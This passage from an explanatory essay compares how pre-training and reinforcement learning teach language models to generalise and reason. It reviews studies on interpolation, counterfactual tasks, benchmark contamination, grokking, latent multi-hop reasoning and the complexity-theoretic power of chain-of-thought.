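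In pre-training, $x$ is text that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, $y$ is the model's own attempt at question $q$, and $A$ is that attempt's advantage. When an attempt succeeds, $A$ is positive and the model learns to predict the attempt much as it learned to predict a web page. Patel, in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating synthetic data, in which the developer uses compute and a checker to find good text, then trains the model to predict it.

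Distillation, in which a model imitates the written output of a stronger one, supports this description. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, reinforcement learning took the base model Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while imitating R1 took it to 72.6%. Plain next-token prediction can therefore teach a model to reason if the training text contains the reasoning. But DeepSeek-AI needed reinforcement learning to get that text, so the result doesn't show that imitation would have discovered the skill.

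Pre-training has no counterpart to the failed attempts that reinforcement learning makes less probable. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reports that models improve less by only imitating their own successes than by reinforcement learning. It cites no experiment, and the reason for such a gap isn't obvious. For a single question with fresh attempts, imitating the successes moves the weights in the same average direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Subtracting the mean reward makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. The gap would have to come from the noise, from training repeatedly on old attempts, or from how each method weights easy and hard questions.

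### What the base model has to bring

Reasoning training also depends on pre-training for its starting point. Brown says that reasoning on top of GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon would get no better at chess by thinking longer. He suggests that reasoning models appeared when they did because base models had become strong enough. According to the podcast's notes, nobody has tested the claim by removing the stronger base models from the sequence.

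There should be a threshold because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a base model solves a question once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time. If it solves the question once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%. A small improvement from pre-training can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning works.

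DeepSeek-AI ran into something like this threshold. It first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports no meaningful improvement on AIME from either. The small models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek-AI then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

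Later results show that size is only part of the explanation. The table combines figures from the survey and from *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system. GRPO is the basic method of comparing attempts within a group.

| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671 billion) | Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning, plain GRPO | 30% |
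| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI's run | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning, DAPO | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitating R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitating R1 | 55.5% |
| MiMo-7B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% |

Xiaomi's MiMo, with 7 billion parameters, beat every reinforcement-learning run here on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so DeepSeek-AI's failure at 7 billion reflects its particular base model and recipe rather than a limit for all models of that size. The recipe also matters a good deal, since the three runs on Qwen2.5-32B differ by 20 points. The largest single improvement in DAPO, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

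*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. One group's reported gains of 10 to 15% did not hold up, and only one model, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across the benchmarks. The starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so the result is little evidence of whether a weak base model can learn to reason from scratch.

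Developers now prepare base models for reinforcement learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes "mid-training", a stage that still uses next-token prediction but on text resembling the tasks that reinforcement learning will use. This raises the model's success rate on those tasks enough for the rewards to be informative. Mid-training makes it hard to say where pre-training stops and reinforcement learning begins.

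Test-time reasoning may depend on pre-training, but that doesn't make scaling them the same process. Brown apparently takes this view, since his 2026 lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, call reasoning models "a new dimension for scaling". Reinforcement learning also doesn't need human text in every domain, since AlphaZero learned board games from self-play alone.

The elicitation view is a stronger claim than Brown's. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe a line of research according to which reinforcement learning only "sharpens" the reasoning a base model already has. If the base model can already produce every solution that the reasoning model finds, and training only makes those solutions more frequent, then pre-training is the only source of ability. Reasoning training and repeated sampling would be two ways of using that ability. The evidence on whether this is true comes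 largely from pass@k studies, which compare what the base and reasoning models can solve when both get many attempts.

### How much a reward can teach

Ord objects that the two objectives supply very different amounts of information. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates how many bits a model can learn from each token it processes or writes, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but context makes most tokens fairly predictable, so he estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

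In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model writes its whole chain of thought before it learns anything. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the verdict carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, 0.81 when 4 attempts in 16 succeed, and 0.08 when 1 in 100 does. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, that means at most 0.0001 bits per token, some 30,000 times less than in pre-training. Ord guesses that tasks which take a person more than an hour need about a million tokens, which widens the gap another hundredfold. His headline range is a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. By the same reckoning, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts told it at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or less than a megabyte.

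Ord's figure of 3 bits per token is too high for the late stages of pre-training. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 2.8 bits per token, of which 2.6 are irreducible, so only about 0.2 bits remain to be learned. Using 0.2 instead of 3 shrinks the gap more than tenfold, but it is still a factor of about 2,000 for chains of 10,000 tokens.

Ord therefore expects reinforcement learning to make models very good at the tasks developers train them on, with much less benefit elsewhere. DeepMind found that training an agent on one Atari game usually impeded its learning of another. Pre-training, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that developers did not have in mind, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord predicts fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning. If he is right, Amodei's argument from breadth is weaker, because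 each kind of task added to reinforcement learning supplies too little information to have the effect that adding kinds of text had on GPT-2.

He concedes that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that a reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that knowing whether an answer was right may be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* builds on this last point, noting that reinforcement learning often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be nearly impossible if only the number of bits mattered. It argues that nearly every bit of reward concerns the task, whereas most of what pre-training teaches is unrelated to it. A few task-relevant bits can therefore adjust a strong base model, though they could not teach a model a language from scratch.

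This answer preserves the continuity between pre-training and reinforcement learning but somewhat weakens Amodei's case. The essay concludes that neither generalises far, and that pre-training only appears to because predicting all kinds of text amounts to practising an enormous number of small tasks. The two would then be alike, but broader training would work by covering more tasks in advance, not by producing a general ability.

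### Skills trained one at a time

Patel also asked Amodei why companies build practice environments to teach models Excel, Slack or a web browser if models can learn on the fly as people do. Amodei replied that nobody pre-trains a model to cover every possible document, and that the environments, like pre-training data, are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalise.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the industry's spending suggests models generalise less well than people from one skill to another. Companies hire specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to draft market research. He says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts and that supplying this data earns billions of dollars a year. A person who has been to school can learn another programming language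 with far fewer teachers.

The spending is weaker evidence than it looks. A company that sells a model to accountants has good reason to train it on accounting, even if the model would have learned most of the job from other tasks, because customers pay for reliability. Patel himself notes that the cost is spread over billions of sessions. To choose between him and Amodei, we would need to know how well a model performs a skill that its developer left out of training.

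Patel's comparison with people is harder to answer. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the ratio is 50,000 to 500,000. Patel rejects the reply that evolution did our pre-training for us, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store a trained network of several terabytes, and because evolution would not explain why models still need so much data for each further skill. A larger network would not close the gap either, since under the corrected Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large one would need about a seventh of Chinchilla's data to reach the same loss.

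Amodei accepts that there is a puzzle here but calls it a "red herring" to treat reinforcement learning as different from pre-training in this respect. He places both somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and guesses that the inefficiency may not matter, partly because trained models also learn from examples in their context. He has a point on the narrow question of continuity, since both kinds of training need far more data than a person does.

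Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes the shared weakness more seriously. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. In his analogy, models are an extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every available problem and then generate more.

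Sutskever does see a difference between the two kinds of training. In his view, more pre-training improved a model more or less uniformly, and nobody had to choose the data because developers used all of it. For reinforcement learning, developers have to choose the tasks, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the benchmarks they want to do well on. That would explain how a model can score highly on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first. But this difference lies in how the examples are chosen, and it could disappear if developers chose a wider range of tasks, as Amodei says they are doing.

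Sutskever doubts that wider training would be enough. People reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he infers that people have a better way of learning than models do, not just a better starting point. He called the gap between people and models "super obvious" but did not measure it. If he is right about the cause, pre-training and reinforcement learning share the limitation that matters most to Chollet, because neither would give a model the human ability to learn something new from little experience.

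## Does pre-training alone do more than memorise and interpolate?

Chollet assumes in his argument that pre-trained networks generalise by interpolation. But "interpolation" has two meanings, and the same network interpolates in one sense and not in the other. In the geometric sense, a network interpolates when a new case lies inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the case lies outside it. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all weighted averages of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

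By this definition neural networks hardly ever interpolate, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). To lie inside the hull, a new point must not go beyond the training data in any direction. Consider only the directions of the coordinate axes, and suppose that the $d$ coordinates are independent. On one coordinate, the new point has the highest or lowest of $N+1$ values with probability $2/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of training points. It therefore stays within the training range on every axis with probability

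$$\left(1-\frac{2}{N+1}\right)^{d}.$$

With 1,000 training points and 1,000 coordinates, this is about 14%, and the point would still have to pass the same test in every slanted direction. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points drawn evenly from a ball, the chance of landing inside the hull goes to zero as $d$ grows unless $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$. At 100 dimensions, that threshold is roughly 11 trillion points.

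New images can fall outside the hull of the training images even after a trained network has turned both into a more compact form. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with an image network that represents each picture as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull. When they kept 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for two collections of photographs. Networks classify such images well, so falling outside the hull does not predict failure.

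Chollet uses "interpolation" in a different sense, to mean moving along the surface on which data lies. In the chapter *Fundamentals of ML* in *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes this surface as a manifold, which is smooth, usually curved, and has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually gives a smudge that is not a digit, but moving along the manifold can morph one digit into the other through a series of images that all look like digits. He thinks a network learns an approximation of the manifold and fills in the gaps between training examples on it.

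Balestriero and colleagues partially answered this by generating data along a single curve that wound through many dimensions. New points still fell outside the hull of the training set unless the set was exponentially large. But this doesn't show that Chollet's claim is false, because the hull is a poor test of it. On the circle that makes blending work for the table modulo 7, the numbers 0 to 6 form the corners of a heptagon. No corner lies inside the hull of the other six, so every number is a case of extrapolation in the geometric sense.

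### What would count against the claim

Chollet's definition is closer to what networks do, but it makes his claim harder to refute because nobody can see the manifold a language model has learned. If researchers infer the manifold from the model's successes, every success counts as interpolation by definition.

To test the claim that pre-training only memorises and interpolates, we must define in advance what counts as close to the training data, for example by how often a task or an answer occurs in ordinary text. The claim then predicts that accuracy will fall as cases become rarer, even when they are no harder, and that a network will not learn a procedure that is exact for every input. Chollet makes both predictions in *Deep Learning with Python*. He writes that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of additions becomes very accurate but never stops making mistakes, because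 a chain of continuous transformations is badly suited to discrete steps such as carrying. He adds that language models that cannot run code get about 70% of additions right and do better on common digits.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the first prediction by taking 11 tasks that language models did well and changing one rule in each. They changed addition from base 10 to base 9, where the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. A model with a general method for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about each changed rule to check that the model had understood it. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 90% of the time.

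These are some of GPT-4's scores, first when it had to answer immediately and then when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Rule changed | At once: usual rule | At once: changed rule | Step by step: usual rule | Step by step: changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9, not 10 | 100.0% | 23.4% | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at 1, not 0 | 58.4% | 18.6% | 73.5% | 24.8% |
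| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for the number of shapes reversed | 100.0% | 21.0% | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 73.8% | 50.0% | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 93.8% | 74.1% | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability to apply the changed rule there. On most of the other tasks, it lost much of its ability but kept some.

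How often people write about a number base predicted GPT-4's accuracy at addition better than how close the base was to 10. When answering at once, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8, which is common in computing, but 23.4% in base 9, which is not. It also scored higher in base 16, another common base, than in base 11 (63.0% against 38.4%). This makes it hard to attribute the lower scores on the changed tasks only to greater difficulty. Sums have more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10, for example, but they have even more in base 8.

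The results do not show that GPT-4 had simply memorised sums. With step-by-step prompting, its accuracy in base 10 fell only from 98.2% for two-digit numbers to 83.4% for four-digit ones, while in base 9 it fell from 38.6% to 14.6%. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 seems more likely to have used a well-practised procedure that works mainly in base 10 than to have stored an answer for each pair. Wu and colleagues instead take the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, but they conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist. They also note that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones.

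### Answers that look like ordinary text

A model's accuracy can also depend on how probable the correct answer is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a network trained to predict text would favour probable text even on tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as reversing a list of words, which has only one right answer. GPT-4 got 97% of reversals right when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable string of words. When decoding a simple cipher, it scored 51% on probable answers and 13% on improbable ones.

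When asked to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each letter shifted by 12 places, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13 places, a cipher that is over 100 times more common on the internet.

Bayes' rule explains how a preference for probable answers could arise without any stored answer. If the network reads the input $x$ with some error, its best guess at the answer $y$ follows

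$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

When decoding is exact, the first factor is zero for every answer but one, so the prior probability $P(y)$ makes no difference. When decoding is noisy, which candidate is chosen depends on the prior, much as people misread a smudged word as a familiar one. GPT-4's results therefore suggest that it decoded imprecisely and filled in the rest with plausible text. Filling in text this way is closer to Chollet's interpolation than to memorisation, because the network can produce a plausible sentence that it never saw in training.

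All these figures come from chat-tuned models from 2023, so they can't show what pre-training alone does or what later models can do. McCoy and some of his colleagues later repeated part of the work on o1.

### Memorising a test, and practising for it

Memorisation in the strict sense is easiest to study when the researcher controls the training data. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with written solutions. Up to 10 copies barely changed the share of problems the models solved. The share rose sharply at around 100 copies, and at 316 it was nearly perfect when the model always chose its most probable next token.

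The models' loss on the test solutions was much more sensitive to contamination than their accuracy was. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the models trained without contamination and estimated the loss these models would approach with unlimited compute. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test already had a lower loss than that. A low loss on a benchmark may therefore mean only that the benchmark was in the training data, even if the model cannot yet reproduce the solutions.

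Memorised solutions also became much less reliable when the researchers sampled tokens at random from the model's own probabilities, with accuracy at 1,000 copies falling by a factor of 40. In the most contaminated models, accuracy fell exponentially with solution length, as one would expect from recitation. If a model recalls each token with probability 0.99 and cannot recover from an error, it completes 37% of 100-token solutions but fewer than 1% of 500-token ones. With less contamination, accuracy fell more slowly with length, roughly as a power law.

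The threshold of 100 copies can't be assumed to hold for large models. The test set holds about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the training text for the largest model in the study. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.0014%. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but training on additional fresh text reduced the effect. The experiment shows how copies of a test set in the training text could make a model appear better at mathematics than it is, but it doesn't measure how much they inflate any commercial model's score.

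A developer can also raise a model's score without leaking any test questions, by adding material that resembles the test to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). For the same pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test, both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

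Memorised test questions would not explain this well. On two other benchmarks, one of school science questions and one of common sense, newer models had no advantage until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had apparently been trained on the format. This weakens the argument that better benchmark scores show better generalisation, but also counts against Chollet's description of such benchmarks as memorisation tests, because a model that trains on one kind of question and then answers new questions of that kind is generalising, though only locally.

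### A network that learns the whole rule

Chollet's second prediction, that networks do not learn exact procedures, is wrong in at least one well-studied case. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table like the one modulo 7, but larger. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on the held-out examples. After many times more training, their accuracy on the held-out examples rose to nearly 100%. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

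Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It had a single transformer layer and trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The algorithm treats addition as rotation:

1. The network represents each number $n$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $wn$. It stores the point as the pair $\cos(wn)$ and $\sin(wn)$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/113$.
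2. It combines the two inputs by the identity $\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching one for the sine. This gives the point reached by turning through one angle and then the other.
3. It scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

With one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, which is a very small margin. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different values of $w$, which widens the margin. Wrapping round from 112 to 0 needs no special step, because a full turn brings the point back to where it started.

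Nanda and colleagues also found that the rotation algorithm had been forming gradually while accuracy on the held-back sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, when training removed the memorised answers. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, seems to have driven that removal, since the general solution works with smaller weights than a table of answers needs. A network can therefore go from memorising answers to using a general rule without any change in its training objective or data.

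So gradient descent can find a procedure that is right for every pair of numbers in the table after training on less than a third of them. The procedure is itself a smooth movement around a circle, so Chollet could call it interpolation on a very well-chosen manifold. But if this counts as interpolation, "only interpolates" no longer implies "makes mistakes on new cases". The network still can't add modulo 112. It also went through its small table thousands of times, whereas a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. Grokking shows that gradient descent can learn exact rules, but it is weak evidence of how many such rules a language model has learned.

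### Which documents a model draws on

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given answer would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training. The study applied them to 5 million pre-training documents and two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It used factual questions and questions that needed a few steps of simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

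For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, but for mathematical questions they usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. They tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, in worked examples or in code. A document that influenced one question about slopes tended to influence others with different numbers, so the models were using something that carried over from one problem to the next.

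This is good evidence against the crude view that a model answers by finding the same question in its training data. It is less of a problem for Chollet, who would expect the model to fetch a stored slope-finding program for a slope question. The evidence is also limited because influence functions are approximations. Ruis and colleagues examined 5 million documents, a small sample of the pre-training data, so an answer could have been in the rest.

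### Picking up a task from examples

In-context learning is the ability of a network with fixed weights to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020. Chollet says the model is only fetching a function it memorised in training. Fetching would not be enough if the task were new, but it is difficult to prove him wrong with a large language model because nobody knows every task in the training text.

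Small experiments avoid this problem by controlling the tasks. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on number-prediction tasks, each with a hidden list of weights $w$. The prompt contains pairs of inputs $x$ and outputs $y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$, and the network has to predict the output for one more input.

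When training included few values of $w$, the network behaved as if every new task were one it had seen, and used the examples in the prompt to pick the closest. This matches Chollet's description almost exactly. Past a certain number of training tasks, the network behaved much like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates $w$ from the examples whatever its value, and it solved tasks that were absent from its training. *Learning to Grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar change using tasks of the form $ax+by$ modulo a fixed number. With enough different pairs of $a$ and $b$ in training, the networks could work out unseen pairs from examples.

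These experiments support Amodei's argument that breadth produces generalisation, at least for networks trained by prediction. With enough variety in the training tasks, learning to infer a task becomes more effective than storing every task. But all the tasks in each experiment came from one family that the researchers had defined, and the networks learned to find the missing numbers in a known formula. They did not have to work out what kind of formula applied, and plain language models' low scores on ARC-AGI-1 suggest that those models were poor at this.

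In Wu and colleagues' base-9 test, adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, with no change to its weights. This shows that GPT-4 originally failed in large part because it didn't apply an ability it could use with better prompting. The gain doesn't show that it learned base 9 from nothing, because it had certainly met other number bases in training and was writing out its steps.

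### What recent models do in a single pass

Researchers separate a network's own abilities from those of written reasoning by asking it to answer immediately. Two-step questions are useful here because the model has to find an intermediate fact without writing it down, but shortcuts are hard to rule out. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" only because the actress and the country often appear together in text.

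In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested models on questions that require combining two facts, leaving out those whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. When the best models knew both facts separately, they combined them about 80% of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but about 5% of the time if it was a year.

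*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out intermediate steps. These answers can't have been memorised, because nobody had written about the invented fact before the experiment. But the models could not combine two invented facts this way, which suggests that knowing two facts is not enough to combine them. One possible reason is that a network has to recall the first fact in its earlier layers and the second in later ones, and fine-tuning may not make a new fact available in both.

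Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have since traced some of these internal steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found internal activity representing Texas before it produced "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore contributed to the answer, and a stored link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that contribution.

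The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimates the rough size of the sum, and another finds its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. Some of this is lookup, since there are only a hundred pairs of final digits to remember, and the rough estimate resembles interpolation. But by combining the two, the model can add pairs of numbers that never appeared together in training, so "memorisation" and "interpolation" describe the parts better than the whole method. The researchers traced these pathways in a simplified copy of the model, and said that the tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

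Single-pass ability has grown a good deal since those models. In *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent Reasoning on Natural Facts* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked models questions that combined facts unlikely to occur together, and the models had to answer immediately. One question was which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon).

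| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model did about as well as chance. Greenblatt also found that the most capable models did much better when he added filler text after the question. The filler contains no information about the answer, so the gain seems to come from the extra computation the network does while processing it.

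He measured mathematics similarly in *Measuring No CoT Math Time Horizon* (2025). Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately without writing out any reasoning, solved half of the problems that would take a person about three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Chollet wrote that scaling had not made networks any better at inferring general programs. This steady improvement without written reasoning is hard to reconcile with his claim, unless it came only from training newer models on more problems of the same kind.

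It is unclear how much of the rise came from pre-training, because reinforcement learning also shaped the newer models' weights, and their developers may have pre-trained them on reasoning written by earlier models. Testing each base model before and after its reasoning training, on the same questions and without letting it write out steps, would separate the effect of pre-training from that of reinforcement learning. Only Google and Anthropic can run this test on Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, because they do not release the base models.

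## What written reasoning lets a fixed network compute

Newer models can combine more facts in a single pass than older ones could, but every network can take only a limited number of dependent steps in that pass. In a transformer, each layer can use only what the layer below has computed, so a network with $L$ layers gets $L$ rounds of computation per pass. A longer prompt gives it more positions to process in parallel but doesn't add rounds.

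Writing a token overcomes this limit, because the next pass starts at the bottom layer with a result that the previous pass may have needed all its layers to compute. Each further token adds another $L$ rounds.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, traces the limit to the parallel design that makes large-scale pre-training practical. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect any network this parallel to face similar restrictions. More pre-training of the same network can't remove the limit, and a larger network raises it only if it has more layers.

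### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. Given a list of swaps, each between two positions, the task is to say where the cups end up.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 4 | D B E C A |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap. A network that writes down the order after every swap only has to find the latest order and the next swap, then exchange two letters. Five cups have 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every step of every list. Even a network that had memorised this table could track a list of any length, as long as it kept its place in the list.

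A network that has to answer immediately can't write down the intermediate orders. It also can't get the answer by counting how often each swap occurs, because the sequence matters. Making the second swap before the first gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E. A long sum modulo 7 is easier in this respect, because the numbers can be added in any order.

The network could still save time by working in parallel. It could merge the first swap with the second and the third with the fourth, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, whereas the number of layers is fixed.

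Complexity theorists believe that no method reduces the number of rounds to a constant for five cups, although such methods exist for four or fewer. They believe this because David Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth, the depth that pairwise merging needs, can be rewritten as a list of rearrangements of five objects. Each rearrangement takes at most four swaps, so a constant-depth shortcut for the cups would give one for all of those problems. Nobody has found such a shortcut or proved that none exists.

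### The theorems

Roughly speaking, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that break up into parallel work. With enough written steps, some transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, make this precise. Write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer solves using $t(n)$ intermediate tokens on inputs of length $n$. Then

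$$\mathsf{CoT}(0)\subseteq\mathsf{TC}^0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{CoT}(\text{polynomial in } n)=\mathsf{P}.$$

$\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows at most polynomially. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1) and can read any number of inputs. $\mathsf{P}$ contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in $n$.

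The number of written steps matters a great deal:

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About $n$ | Every problem a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups, and some others |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$ |

Very short chains of reasoning add little because a wide circuit can try every possible chain at once. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 different sequences.

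Merrill and Sabharwal show that long chains are enough by constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. When the machine needs to read a position on the tape, attention finds the most recent token that records a write there. A computation of $t$ steps therefore takes about $t$ tokens. If an algorithm needs $n^2$ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a chain of about a million, and they note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

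Both halves of the result assume that the network calculates with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to store a position in the text. The construction also needs three idealisations, though the upper limits hold without them:

- Attention averages equally over the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest.
- Each position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself.
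- Each layer can select part of its input before normalising it, which is slightly more general than the standard design.

Real models store each value in a fixed number of bits, often 16, and round after every operation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. Without written steps, the network is restricted to $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which is $\mathsf{TC}^0$ without the majority gates. Such a network can't even decide whether an arbitrarily long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. With $T$ written steps, it can carry out any circuit of $T$ gates by writing the output of one gate per token. But the theorem allows a different network for each input length, so it doesn't show that a single network can handle every length.

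### How many steps trained networks manage

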